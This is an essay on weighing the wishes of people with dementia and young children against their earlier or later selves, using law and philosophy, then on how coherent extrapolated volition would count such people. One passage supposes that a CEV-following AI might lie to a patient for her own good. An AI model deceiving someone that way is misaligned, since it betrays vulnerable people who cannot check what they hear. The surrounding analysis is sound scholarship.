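Carter wants to ask only what the patient *authentically* prefers, rather than weigh past preferences against present ones. She takes her account of authenticity from the philosopher John Christman, who holds, roughly, that a wish is authentic if the person would not feel deeply alienated from it on reflection. In his account, people don't have to choose their wishes or fit them into a life story. Christman did require the capacity to reflect adequately, which Margo doesn't have, but Carter drops this requirement. She argues that since Christman already allows the reflection to be hypothetical, a decision-maker can do it on Margo's behalf, using what Margo says and does.

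The result depends on which Margo we imagine reflecting. The healthy woman who signed the directive would reject her present wish to live, but Carter thinks she is the wrong person to ask, because she didn't know what living with dementia was like. Carter instead imagines today's Margo with the ability to reflect. This Margo is happy every day, so she would probably feel alienated from the directive and not from her wish to go on living. Carter concludes that doctors should overrule the directive if the treatment is safe and Margo's only reason for refusing it was to avoid living with dementia.

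Carter would keep directives. Suppose Margo had also refused resuscitation because it can break a frail person's ribs and is unlikely to work. Nothing in her present behaviour suggests that she has stopped minding pain, so her doctors should respect that refusal. Carter therefore wants people to write down their reasons when they make a directive, so that others can check later whether those reasons still hold.

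This is sensible advice whatever one thinks of the theory, but the theory has a problem, which Carter partly acknowledges. If we gave Margo back the ability to reflect, she might start to worry again about how dementia affects her life as a whole. Carter replies that Margo will always have dementia, so we needn't consider worries she shows no sign of having. But if the imagined Margo must have all the effects of dementia, she can't reflect, and if we may remove one of them, Carter needs to explain why we shouldn't remove others too. The difficulty is plainer in Ruth's case. If we gave her back enough understanding to reflect on her request, she might well remember why she stopped eating pigs.

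Franklin-Hall imagines consulting the healthy Ruth after she has met her present self, while Carter imagines consulting the present Ruth after a small improvement. The choice of which Ruth to imagine largely determines which self prevails, even though each procedure sounds neutral.

### How far people may bind their later selves

Even if the earlier self has some authority, she may have less than she would like. The philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil has argued that people have only limited authority over the incompetent selves they may become. Suppose Ruth had written at sixty that if she ever asked for meat, her carers should lock her in her room until she stopped. They shouldn't follow that instruction. A healthy woman may put herself through a great deal for her principles, but she can stop when it becomes too much. Ruth, locked in her room, couldn't revoke the instruction, and as far as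 she could tell, she never chose the principle behind it.

A limit of this kind would rule out cruel instructions, but some directives could still bind. Margo's case remains difficult because letting her die of untreated pneumonia need not be cruel if her doctors keep her comfortable. Any limit that protects her has to rest on the value of what she would lose.

Toomey (2021), in *How to End Our Stories*, surveyed 235 older Americans online and interviewed 25 more in retirement communities in Brookline, Massachusetts. He compared three views about when the law should let the decisions of someone with dementia stand. On the first view, this depends on how well her brain is working when she decides; on the second, on whether the decision fits her defining values; and on the third, on whether it follows from her life story. Almost all participants reasoned in the third way. They wanted to keep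 the legal power to decide for as long as they were the same person, by which they meant as long as their life story continued in them.

Toomey also asked those surveyed how others should decide for them after that. Most (63%) sided with the earlier self, wanting the decision they would have made themselves. Another 33% wanted an independent judgment of their best interests, and 4% would let the decision-maker consider his own interests too.

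Toomey says his study was small, but even a larger sample would have given only the earlier self's side of the dispute, because he asked older people how the law should treat them if they *began* to develop dementia. Franklin-Hall quotes the writer Christine Bryden, who has lived with dementia for many years, as saying, "I am who I am now". Her words don't settle the dispute any more than the survey does, but they show that the person who bears the consequences may see things differently.

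Toomey (2021), in *As Long As I'm Me*, argues that because property belongs to particular people, whether someone with dementia can give hers away should depend on whether she is still the same person as its owner, not on how well she can reason. This might allow Ms. Bell to give away her heirlooms even if she would fail a test of mental capacity. Toomey warns that decisions about life and death may be different.

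### The adult a child will become

In a 1980 essay, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a *right to an open future*. He observed that some rights, such as the right to choose a religion or a career, belong only to adults. A child can't exercise these rights yet, but other people can violate them in advance by making sure she never will. Feinberg called them *rights-in-trust*, because adults must keep them safe for her until she grows up. For example, a baby can't walk down the street, but someone who destroyed the use of her legs would already have violated her right to do so one day.

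Feinberg worried mainly about parents and communities that close off a child's options, for example by ending her schooling early. But a child's own wishes can also close them off, as when a four-year-old passionately refuses to wear the patch that would save the sight in one eye. The right to an open future explains why her parents should insist that she wear it.

It gives much less guidance about ordinary choices. Claudia Mills, another American philosopher, objected in 2003 that nobody can keep all of a child's options open. A child can't spend the same hour practising the piano and playing football, and one who tries a little of everything may never find out what it is like to be good at something. Parents have to favour some futures over others, and one reasonable way to choose is to go by what the child already loves.

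Feinberg also saw that we can't simply ask which upbringing the adult will approve of, because her upbringing will shape what she approves of. A girl whose parents encourage her dancing may become a woman who is glad they did. If they had encouraged chess, she might have been just as glad of that.

Franklin-Hall, in *On Becoming an Adult* (2013), asked why parents may overrule older children as well. Many teenagers can think about their lives roughly as well as some adults whom nobody may overrule, so a lack of ability can't be the whole explanation. He argued that the stage of life matters in itself. Childhood and adolescence are a time for preparing to run one's own life, so adults may direct a capable sixteen-year-old's education in ways that would be insulting to a thirty-year-old. This argument supports the authority of parents and teachers, but it doesn't imply that what a child cares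 about now is worth less than what she will care about later.

A child's present care can outweigh her later interests. Suppose the three-year-old girl who worries about her baby brother has a slightly uneven walk. A clinic abroad could correct it, but she would have to live there for eight months without him. If the treatment would save her life, her parents should send her. But if it would only make her a slightly more graceful adult, they could reasonably refuse to spare her the separation. It would be odd for her to complain at thirty that they had put her love for her brother before her walk.

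The clearest case is a child who will never grow up. If a four-year-old with an incurable illness wants to spend her last weeks at home with her grandfather, she has no later self whose interests could conflict with that wish, and everyone would still give her wish some weight. So a young child's present wishes must matter in their own right, though this is usually hard to see because most children have so much more future to consider.

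The Revision Model doesn't provide a way to weigh the present against the future, but it helps to sort the cases. In *Remaining True to Ourselves*, Franklin-Hall says that it would be strange to ignore the values a child is likely to have later just because she values some things now. He also mentions the philosopher Richard Brandt's example of a six-year-old boy who wants to ride a roller-coaster on his fiftieth birthday. Nobody owes him that ride if he no longer wants it at fifty, because he can understand the old wish and has dropped it. So a child's cares have little authority over her adult life, but they can have a good deal over her childhood. They conflict with her later values only when a single decision affects both periods.

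### What the law does

English law requires decision-makers to consider both selves but gives neither priority. Under section 4(6) of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, anyone deciding what is in the best interests of someone who lacks capacity must consider her past and present wishes and feelings, especially any relevant written statement she made while she had capacity. They must also consider the beliefs and values that would probably influence her if she had capacity, and any other factors she would then consider. This rule would cover both Ruth's dinner and her old vegetarian convictions. In 2017 the Law Commission recommended requiring decision-makers to give particular weight to the person's wishes and feelings, but Parliament left this out when it amended the Act in 2019, so the section kept its original wording.

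*Wye Valley NHS Trust v B* (2015) shows how much weight a judge may give to the wishes of someone who lacks capacity. Mr B was seventy-three, had a long-standing mental illness and heard the voices of angels and the Virgin Mary. His foot was so badly infected that he would soon die unless surgeons amputated his leg, but he fiercely opposed the operation. Mr Justice Peter Jackson, who visited him in hospital, agreed that he lacked capacity. The hospital wanted the judge to give little weight to beliefs that came from the illness. He replied that it made no more sense to think of Mr B without them than to think of an unmusical Mozart, and ruled that forcing the operation on him would not be in his best interests.

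That reply resembles Carter's refusal to imagine Margo without dementia. But Mr B had lived with his illness and his religious beliefs for many years, so he had no healthy self from recent years who disagreed with him. The case shows that a wish can deserve great weight even if illness helped to produce it, but not what a judge should do when illness has replaced one set of convictions with another.

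A formal refusal of treatment that is valid and applies to the situation binds doctors under the Act, whatever they think is best for the patient. But it stops being valid if the patient has done anything "clearly inconsistent" with it remaining her fixed decision. In a 2021 case about a Jehovah's Witness with dementia, a judge accepted that this can include things a patient says or does after losing capacity. If other courts follow him, a patient like Margo in England might undo her own directive by continuing to ask for treatment, which Dworkin thought she could not do.

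The Mental Capacity Act mostly covers people aged sixteen and over. When a court decides about a younger child's upbringing, the Children Act 1989 makes the child's welfare paramount and requires the court to consider her wishes and feelings in light of her age and understanding. A three-year-old's love for her brother would therefore carry some weight, but it wouldn't decide the case.

The Netherlands has faced an especially stark form of this conflict because Dutch law lets a doctor end a patient's life on the basis of an earlier written request. *Mutatis mutandis on euthanasia and advanced dementia in the Netherlands* describes how a geriatrician ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia in a nursing home in The Hague in 2016. The doctor first put a sedative in the woman's coffee without telling her. When the woman later tried to get up, her relatives held her still.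 Five bodies ruled on the case over four years. According to Asscher and van de Vathorst, the geriatrician was the first doctor prosecuted since the Dutch euthanasia act of 2002, and she was acquitted in September 2019.

The Dutch Supreme Court (2020) agreed with the acquittal. It held that a doctor may follow a written request even when advanced dementia has left the patient unable to express her will, as long as the request specifically covers that situation and the doctor meets the other legal requirements. One of these is that the patient must now be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. A contented patient like Margo therefore couldn't receive euthanasia, however clearly she had asked for it earlier.

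The court gave the patient's present behaviour a limited role. A doctor may not proceed if the patient's words or actions show that her condition is not the one she described in her request. The court treated them as evidence about her condition, not as a new decision that cancels the old one. It even allowed doctors to give medication beforehand in case the patient behaves irrationally or unpredictably. This is worrying, because it may be very hard to tell an unpredictable movement from an objection, and a sedated patient can't object at all.

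The Dutch Supreme Court's *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia from individuals suffering* explains that the ruling also set aside a disciplinary decision against the doctor, because the disciplinary body had wrongly thought there was no room to interpret the woman's request. The ruling did not legally affect the doctor, because the court was only clarifying the law for future cases. DutchNews.nl's *More room for doctors to grant euthanasia to deeply demented patients* (2020) reported that the guidance for doctors became less strict later that year as a result.

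In October 2026 Belgium was debating whether a person with advanced dementia should be able to block the euthanasia she had requested earlier. The Brussels Times' *Belgian Christian Democrats ignite debate on euthenasia in advanced dementia cases* describes draft rules that would let people request euthanasia in advance, for instance for the time when they no longer recognize their children. The Christian Democrats want doctors to stop if the patient later says no or shows signs of resisting, even if she has reached the stage she described. Their coalition partner Vooruit wants people to be confident that doctors will honour their declarations. A geriatrician told the newspaper De Standaard that, according to surveys, 80% of doctors would not want to perform euthanasia on a patient who seemed to resist. The government had not settled the rules.

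### If neither self outranks the other

Perhaps there is no right answer about whether Margo's earlier convictions or her present wish to live should count for more. This would differ from a tie, because if the two options were equally good, any small advantage should settle the matter, such as antibiotics that tasted slightly better. It would be absurd to decide whether Margo lives on that basis. When a small improvement to one option doesn't settle which is better, the philosopher Joseph Raz took this as a mark that we can't rank them at all.

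If we can't rank the two selves, both still count. Carers should look first for something that serves both, as the soya sausage does, and reject anything that is worse for both. They should not always follow the earlier self just because she was more articulate, or the present one just because she is in the room.

When nothing serves both, the carers have to decide on some other ground, such as whether they can correct a mistake. If Margo's doctors treat her pneumonia, they can reconsider when she next falls ill, but they can't reconsider if they let her die. This is a good reason for caution, but it applies at every later illness too, so Margo's directive would be overridden every time. Carers who always decide this way are in effect ranking her present cares above her earlier wishes.

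Another ground is how much each self stands to lose. Ruth's old conviction can outweigh her wish for a sausage but not her need for pain relief, and nobody has to decide first which Ruth has more authority in general. The same goes for the girl and the woman she will become. Such comparisons work when one loss is clearly much greater than the other, which isn't so in Margo's case. Living on would spoil her life by the standard of her earlier convictions, but her present self would lose everything she enjoys if she died. Two careful doctors could decide her case differently without either being mistaken.

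## How coherent extrapolated volition treats people who do not reflect on their wishes

Margo's doctors have to decide about one patient, but an AI that followed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would need some view of what every living person wants, including Margo and the three-year-old girl. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wanted the AI to act on humanity's extrapolated wishes rather than its programmers' moral principles, because the programmers would probably get some of those principles wrong and might never be able to correct them.

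Yudkowsky warned that he might scrap coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) within a year, but people still discuss it. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a forerunner of its own approach, which doesn't assume that extrapolation would lead to one coherent answer. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online reference page that Yudkowsky and others last updated in August 2023, recommends CEV only for people who are extremely confident that they can give an AI a complicated goal. It says CEV is far too hard for a first attempt.

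### Fred, the diamond and Steve

Yudkowsky explains the proposal with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knew this and handed him box A would be doing what Fred asked without helping him. Yudkowsky calls the choice of box A Fred's *decision* and says that Fred's *volition* is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

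Most questions need larger changes than one extra fact, so CEV has four clauses about how to improve people before asking what they want.

- **"Knew more"** is the change Fred needs when he chooses a box.
- **"Thought faster"** covers people who would find a better plan if they had more time. Yudkowsky imagines someone trying to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, who after another week's thought would see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. He lets the clause cover thinking *better* too, as if the person had more brain cells.
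- **"Were more the people we wished we were"** covers the parts of ourselves that we would change if we could.
- **"Had grown up farther together"** is there because people change one another's minds. The AI shouldn't predict what each of us would become alone in a padded cell.

Yudkowsky uses Fred again to explain the third clause. Fred has decided to kill a man called Steve, and says that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. The AI finds in Fred's mind that his real motive is hatred of Steve. But Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. Celestial beings are a myth among his people, but the AI predicts that his wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger even after he learned they weren't real. With less hatred, he would be horrified that he had ever wanted to kill Steve. Yudkowsky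 concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

This is close to Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires, since Fred has a wish about which of his feelings should move him. The account fits Fred well, but Yudkowsky wrote the clause for people who have such wishes, so it is hard to apply to people who don't.

After extrapolating everyone's wishes, the AI should act only on the parts that fit together. Yudkowsky gives this as the meaning of "coherent" in a remark quoted in the summary of CEV on LessWrong, a forum he founded. The word doesn't imply that anybody's extrapolated wishes will all fit together. A strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak and confused one held by 60%, so this isn't a majority vote.

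### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky describes three ways an extrapolation can become less reliable, including spread and muddle, though he calls his definitions ad hoc. *Spread* is unpredictability. If Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can work out, his volition about bananas has spread. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if he got one and complain indignantly if he didn't.

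*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain someone's volition to him as he is now, and how firm the steps leading to it were. If he would readily agree after hearing the explanation, the distance is short. If he would need a long education and a lot of argument before it became obvious, the distance is medium. If he would find it completely incomprehensible, the distance is long.

Yudkowsky wanted all three to make the AI cautious, especially about causing things rather than preventing them. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

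### What Yudkowsky wrote about infants and Alzheimer's disease

Yudkowsky brings up infants when he asks why the AI shouldn't give each person her own extrapolated wish, which might seem fairer than a collective process in which a majority can overrule everyone else. One of his answers is that humanity could start with a collective process and later choose an individual one, but couldn't switch from an individual process to a collective one, because separate individuals would have no shared way of changing the rules.

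Yudkowsky's other answer concerns infants, people with brain damage and people with Alzheimer's disease. If the AI extrapolated each of them separately, he says, their minds might turn out to be too simple, morally and socially, for them "to want to be rescued" in the sense that most other people give the word. A six-month-old has no plan to grow up. Yudkowsky says the idea that she will become an adult exists only in her genes and her parents. An AI that made what was in her mind more powerful might turn her into what he calls a "super-infant".

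Yudkowsky thinks that giving every infant her own wish would be following a philosophy "off a cliff", but he doesn't claim to know that it would be wrong. People in the thirty-second century might say that infants should decide for themselves what to become. Or they might require every mind to reach a certain stage first, so that a six-year-old would have to grow into an eighteen-year-old before deciding. He would leave this to humanity's combined volition, which could correct him if he was mistaken, because giving infants their wishes would settle the question before anybody had considered it.

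This worry is reasonable for six-month-olds, but it is much less clear that it applies to everyone on Yudkowsky's list. He mentions Alzheimer's disease in a single question and doesn't distinguish its stages. Martha, who took part in research because it might help other people, has much more moral complexity than a baby, and she might very much want to be "rescued" if that meant getting her memory back.

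Yudkowsky wants the AI to start from "humanity's billions as they exist today", which includes infants. But in his collective process, a baby is safe mainly because *other people* want her to grow up. He seems to have seen this as a strength, and it probably is one for a six-month-old.

### Why count people who have no power?

Arbital asks directly why CEV should include "very young children", tribes that have never heard of AI and people whose bodies have been frozen in the hope of reviving them. None of them can support or oppose the project. The page gives four reasons for including them:

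1. CEV is partly an attempt not to be "a jerk", and ignoring powerless living people seems worse in this respect than ignoring the dead.
2. These people will be present in the future that the AI shapes.
3. Their relatives might take offence if the AI ignored them.
4. "Everyone alive" is a simple boundary, on which people who disagree about much else could settle.

Arbital doesn't mention dementia here, but most of these reasons apply to Margo as well. She is alive and may have relatives who would mind. The point about the future is weaker for a frail woman of eighty-five, unless the AI can extend her life.

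Only the first two reasons concern the child herself. The third would not protect an orphan whom nobody remembered. The fourth fails if people find another boundary just as natural, which an unnamed commenter on the page thinks they could. Someone might propose equal weight for every creature that an AI can extrapolate, or for everyone who has ever lived, or weight in proportion to a person's present influence, which would give a three-year-old almost none.

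Arbital's reasons for leaving out other mammals raise a further problem, because they also apply to a six-month-old. The reasons are that the mammals' extrapolated wishes might be very strange, that humanity's volition can protect them anyway if that is right, and that they aren't sponsoring the project or likely to be angry about it. The page acknowledges that the first two reasons alone would also allow the AI's builders to extrapolate only themselves.

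Arbital then suggests a safeguard against a selfish majority, but this would give small children less influence. The project's contributors would have an extrapolated vote, weighted by how much they contributed, on whether to accept the result for everyone. If they rejected it, the AI would try again, leaving out anyone whose extrapolated self wouldn't care about other people's welfare if given unchecked power. Margo and the girl contributed nothing, so they would have no vote. Arbital doesn't discuss how babies would fare in the second attempt, but an AI that extrapolated only what is in a six-month-old's mind might well exclude the baby. The girl would have a better chance of being included because she already worries about her brother.

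### Does it matter whether they count?

Leaving out children's own wishes would often make little practical difference, because CEV has the AI act on wishes that people widely share, and nearly all adults want small children to be safe and close to those who love them. But adults and children might disagree about school. Yudkowsky lists sending children to school, along with keeping chimpanzees in cages, among the practices that future people might look back on with horror. If children's own wishes don't count, the AI will settle this question by extrapolating only the wishes of the people who send them.

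Adults might also turn out less kind than we hope. Yudkowsky considered a case in which 80% of extrapolated humanity votes to disenfranchise the other 20%, and called it "a real possibility". He still refused to write a list of rights into the AI at the start, because he thought if he wrote ten he would get at least three wrong. He relied instead on a "Last Judge", a person who might review the outcome, with the power only to approve it or stop it.

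*Position* (2026) objects that CEV is "volitional all the way down", since the standard of success is always what humanity would want. It proposes a minimum of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that no wish could override. This might protect Margo from being lied to. An AI following CEV could lie to her for her own good if it concluded that idealized humanity approved, and people who can't check what they hear are easy to deceive. But an honest and competent AI could still ignore what she cares about.

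### Counting someone after changing what she wants

CEV can leave a person out in two ways. The AI might never extrapolate her volition, which is the possibility Arbital discusses. Or it might include her but improve her so much that what she cares about disappears before anyone counts it. Yudkowsky doesn't draw this distinction, and he never applies his clauses to a particular child or patient. The claims below about the girl and Margo are inferences from his text, and he might dispute them.

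The girl wants to put her blanket over her brother because he is ill. If she knew that it would make his fever worse, she would want to take it off. Knowing more would change her request but not her concern for him, just as Fred goes on wanting the diamond.

Giving the girl a little more time to think is harmless too. She might realize that she could ask her grandmother for help. But if the AI may also make her cleverer, it isn't obvious where it should stop. A girl who could reason like a doctor would see that the drawing she is saving for her brother will do nothing for his fever, and she might lose interest in it.

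The clause about growing up together changes her most. Yudkowsky seems to have had in mind adults who still have something to learn from one another, but the girl has to get through an ordinary childhood first. When a reader asked him how extrapolation works, he compared it to giving someone new knowledge, letting her think for a year, and seeing what her opinion was "after growing up for fifty years". At fifty-three, the girl will probably still love her brother, but she is unlikely to care whether he saw the drawing. If the AI asks the woman of fifty-three, it counts the girl as a starting point but loses most of what mattered to her at three.

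A defender could reply that this woman would want small girls, including the one she once was, to have what matters to them. She may well want that, but then the girl's wish counts only because a sympathetic adult takes it up, and her parents could have done that without any extrapolation.

The girl could also become many different women, depending on her upbringing, so her volition has far more spread than a sixty-year-old's. Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open where the future is unpredictable. That would help protect her open future, but it wouldn't give her much influence now.

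Muddled wishes are not a good reason to ignore her either. Many toddlers are like Yudkowsky's person who complains both with and without the banana, but a girl can be muddled about bananas and quite clear about her brother. Arbital also argues that an AI can help people whose preferences conflict. Its example is someone who prefers onions on her pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. We could see what she picked when offered all three, give her the one she would enjoy most, or let her choose and make sure none was poisonous. None of these requires her to think about her preferences, so they would work for a three-year-old.

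Margo's case is different, because even the clause about knowledge may change her a great deal. Suppose she has pneumonia and says she wants treatment. To predict what she would want if she *knew* that she had once refused it and why, the AI has to imagine her remembering those facts long enough to consider them. She can't do that now, so the AI has to imagine her with some of her memory restored. If it also imagines her thinking better, the imagined Margo will have lost much of her dementia. The AI may then be predicting the wishes of someone much like the woman who signed the directive, rather than those of the woman who paints the same picture every day.

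### Two readings of "the people we wished we were"

The girl and Margo may have no wishes about which of their desires should move them. The third clause affects them differently depending on which of two readings we use. Yudkowsky doesn't separate these readings, so the names used for them here are not his.

On the *veto reading*, the AI drops a wish only if the person would disown it. On the *approval reading*, the AI keeps a wish only if the person would approve of it. The two readings mostly give the same result for an ordinary adult with settled opinions about her own desires, but they give different results for someone who has no such opinions.

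| The wish | Veto reading | Approval reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fred's wish to kill Steve | Drop it, since he would disown it | Drop it, since he wouldn't approve of it |
| A woman's wish to see more of her brother, which she is glad to have | Keep it | Keep it |
| The three-year-old's wish for her brother to get well | Keep it, since she has nothing against it | Drop it, since she has never approved of it |
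| Margo's wish to paint, if she can no longer assess her wishes | Keep it | Drop it |

If a person has no wishes about her wishes, all of her wishes count under the veto reading, because she disowns none of them, but none count under the approval reading, because she approves of none. We can't use the story of Fred and Steve to decide which reading is right, because Fred would disown his wish to kill and also wouldn't approve of it, so both readings exclude it.

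Other parts of Yudkowsky's text give some support to the approval reading. His definition of CEV adds that the AI should extrapolate us "as we wish that extrapolated". He explains that a volition should take into account "only those desires and aspects of your personality" that the person would want it to. The AI would ask whether Fred wants a desire included before it asks what Fred's volition is. The word "only" implies that a desire is left out unless the person approves it, and a three-year-old has never approved any of her desires.

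However, Yudkowsky says that agreement between people grows stronger as they support their wishes with "stronger emotions or more settled philosophy". Either is enough, so under this rule the girl's fear for her brother gives her wish weight even though she has no philosophy. Yudkowsky also says that even a passing whim counts for something, and he lists "juvenile mischief" among the things in humanity that he values and wants to protect.

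Two points weaken the case for counting her. A rule about how much weight a wish has doesn't apply to a wish that the AI has already excluded. Yudkowsky also demoted the rule about emotions in the same essay, when he decided that his rules about coherence and influence belonged to a pleasant world that people might later choose to live in, and might or might not be part of the AI's starting procedure. He didn't demote the rule about "only those desires", so the text as it stands favours the approval reading.

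He may not have intended this result. He seems to have written the rule to exclude desires like Fred's hatred, and the veto reading would exclude them equally well. A defender can also point to the word "would". The girl hasn't approved of her love for her brother, but she probably *would* if she could think about it. Her wish would then count, but only if the AI first gives her the ability to think about it.

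### Wishes that a person could never follow

Yudkowsky thought that a person helping a friend shouldn't extrapolate the friend's volition further than the friend would readily agree to. If the friend says he has heard the helper's argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. Yudkowsky notes that society recognizes "dangerous exceptions", such as parents and children, but he doesn't say how these exceptions should work. A three-year-old can't understand the helper's argument well enough to disagree with it.

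Yudkowsky's definition of distance combines how hard a volition is to explain to someone with how firmly it follows from that person's wishes. In a healthy adult these usually go together, because an adult can follow a firm step once somebody explains it. In a young child they may not. Suppose a girl needs an injection that will protect her from a serious disease. She wants to stay well, but she hates needles and can't understand how a needle today prevents an illness next year. The injection follows from her wish to stay well about as firmly as such steps ever do, which makes the distance short, but it is long if we go by what she could understand.

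If distance depends on what people can understand, almost everything the AI extrapolates for the girl or for Margo is at a long distance. Under Yudkowsky's original rules, distance weakens "do this" much faster than "don't do that", so the woman of fifty-three could hardly use her supposed wisdom to rearrange the girl's life, and the AI would have to stay close to what the girl wants now. That protects the girl, but the same rules would weaken her influence on what happens to everybody else. She and an adult might have the same extrapolated wish, with hers at a long distance and the adult's at a medium one merely because nobody could explain it to her. Her wish would then count for less than the adult's.

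If we go by firmness, she keeps her influence, but the AI can act on wishes she would never recognize. Parents rightly do this whenever they vaccinate a child. It is more troubling when the AI concludes that how she lives should change completely, and when she will never become able to judge that conclusion, as Margo won't.

### Whose wishes are they after the improvements?

Yudkowsky responds to the worry that extrapolation replaces people by saying that it has to climb "from the foothills of your current self." The AI has to find out what *we* would count as wiser, starting from how we judge now, and may not impose its own idea of wisdom.

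This works for Fred because he already hopes to become someone who doesn't hate, and that hope provides the direction. The girl provides a little direction, since she may badly want to be big enough to carry her brother and may be ashamed of having hit him. A six-month-old provides none. Margo may be annoyed with herself when she can't find a word, which would mean she has some wish to be different, or she may be perfectly content as she is.

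Adding knowledge can be justified without relying on such wishes. The girl wants her brother to get well, and knowing about the blanket helps her get what she wants. The ability to reflect is different, because it can also lead her to give up what she wants. That is no objection in Fred's case, since he would welcome losing his hatred. But if the girl has no wish for this ability, an AI that adds it is following other people's idea of improvement.

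Later descriptions of CEV make this problem worse. Yudkowsky's third clause in 2004 was about who people wished they were, so it might not apply to someone without such wishes. Arbital replaces it with the condition that we knew ourselves perfectly and had better self-control. *Positive Alignment* likewise includes being more "reflective" among the improvements. In these versions, the AI adds reflection to everyone, whether or not they wish for it. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* acknowledges that self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control which other parts. In Fred's case, the controlling part could plausibly be his wish to be free of hatred. The girl has no part that is already in charge, so the AI would have to create one and then obey it.

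Extrapolating a three-year-old's wishes may still yield some that are her own. Her love for her brother may well survive, and if an older and wiser version of her still wanted him to be well, it would be odd to call that a stranger's wish, since it would have grown from hers. The wishes at risk are those that depend on her being three, such as wanting her mother to stay until she falls asleep. If an AI asked her improved self about these, it would be asking someone who no longer had them.

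Theories that rely on an idealized adviser face an objection that is especially worrying in Margo's case. A commenter on Arbital's page about CEV attributes to Sobel the objection that a perfected version of a person might find her actual life so poor by comparison that the adviser would recommend ending it. The commenter replies that we should give the adviser only knowledge and skills the person could gain with enough time and resources, so that the adviser would see her actual self as misinformed rather than hopeless. That may work for Fred, but it doesn't work for Margo, because at present no amount of time or money would restore her memory.

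### Should the AI start with Margo now or before her illness?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates patients who were once able to make the relevant decision from patients who never were. For those who once were, it seems natural to ask what they would choose if they could. The girl has no earlier self to consult in this way, so the AI has to start with her as she is. For Margo, the AI could start with either her present self or her earlier one.

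Yudkowsky's text favours starting with Margo as she is now, since it refers to people as they exist today, a person's "current self" and a reading of her present brain. But the result depends heavily on when the AI is switched on. Ten years earlier, it would have started with the woman who signed the directive.

Philosophers writing about dementia disagree about the choice, though not with AI in mind. *Dementia, Advance Directives, and Second‐Order Volitions* (2026) uses Frankfurt's theory to argue that the earlier self should usually prevail, particularly once the patient has lost the capacity for second-order volitions and can't meaningfully reject what she used to value. Walsh argues in *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives* that dementia transforms a person, and that the resulting changes in preference are legitimate and deserve moral weight.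 On Walsh's view, what Margo wants now is a reasonable place to start. Franklin-Hall would give some weight to both selves.

Arbital's moral theory doesn't settle the matter either, because its answer depends on whether Margo is speaking before her illness or now. It holds that what is right for a given person is fixed by extrapolating her mind at a particular moment. A pill that made someone want to murder children wouldn't make murder right, because when she says "right" today, the word refers to what her mind as it is today would conclude. Before her illness, Margo could have said that dementia, likewise, would change what she wanted but not what was right for her. Margo now could answer, if she were able to, that an AI that restored her old outlook would also be changing what she wants and not what is right for her.

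The AI's starting point may matter less than it seems. It could start with the earlier Margo and give her knowledge she lacked when she signed the directive, including how happy she would be with her paints. Or it could start with Margo now and restore her memory and reasoning. Either way, it ends up with a woman who can think clearly and knows what both parts of her life were like. If the two extrapolations agree, the AI needn't choose between the earlier Margo and the present one. The extrapolated Margo might tear up the directive if she had signed it only because she expected to be miserable, but she might insist on it if she had signed it because she thought a life without self-awareness was beneath her.

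The extrapolations of the earlier and the present Margo will agree only if missing knowledge and reasoning account for all of the difference between them, and they may not. Perhaps Margo no longer minds losing her self-awareness because the disease has changed what she cares about, and no amount of information would make her mind again. The AI would then have to decide whether to restore the old feeling as well. Restoring it would mean choosing the earlier Margo. Otherwise, the AI would be extrapolating a woman who never existed, with the memory and intelligence Margo had at sixty and the feelings she has now.

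## Ways to count these people's cares in value extrapolation

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) could leave out what the three-year-old girl cares about, or change it so much that her own concern disappears. At least four proposals might do better, and two cases help to compare them.

In the first case, the girl's ten-month-old brother has a cough. She wants to give him a spoonful of honey because her grandmother gives her honey when she coughs. She doesn't know that honey can cause infant botulism, a rare but serious illness, in babies under one. She also doesn't want to start nursery, because she would be away from him all day.

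The second case develops an example that Jaworska used in 1999. A man with moderate dementia, whom we can call Walter, badly wants a new truck. He also loves his grandchildren and doesn't realize that the truck would use up the money he has saved for them.

| Proposal | The girl | Walter |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them to everyone else's extrapolated wishes | Adults stop the honey and decide about nursery | Other people decide about the truck |
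| Extrapolate every sentient being | A wiser version of her has a say, and so do a vast number of animals | The same |
| Correct facts and means but keep cares fixed | No honey, but her wish to be near her brother counts | The savings are safe, and the AI looks for another way to give him what he wants from a truck |
| Predict wishes from records | She has almost no records | The AI mostly predicts what he wanted before his illness |

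### Leaving them to everyone else

Under the first proposal, the AI extrapolates the values of only those people who can reflect, and looks after the girl and Walter as far as those people want it to. Arbital would include young children, but its argument for leaving out other mammals could help defend this proposal.

The argument starts from the premise that if the AI's builders wrongly leave animals out, humanity's extrapolated wishes can bring them in later. But if the builders wrongly give animals a say, the animals' votes may prevent anyone from correcting the mistake. Arbital describes a scenario in which the animals outvote us and choose a world where they rule as "God-Emperors" over other suffering animals.

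Animals left out of the extrapolation could still be protected, because a few people who care strongly can outweigh many who hardly care. A vegan, for example, could use her share of influence to protect animals. Arbital argues that this is fair, since people with other concerns have to use their shares on those.

The argument is much weaker for the girl and Walter. Hardly anyone doubts that they matter, so we are unlikely to regret including them. If we leave them out, we can correct that only if the people with a say turn out to want to. Nobody knows what a very clever squirrel would want, but we have a better idea of what the girl and Walter would want, because every adult was once three and Walter could reflect until a few years ago. The worry about strange wishes is stronger for a newborn.

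The point about fairness counts against the proposal. The girl's mother would have to use some of her influence to protect her daughter, while a neighbour without children could use all of his for what he wants. Walter's daughter would be in the same position. An orphan, or an old man with no family, would have to rely on strangers.

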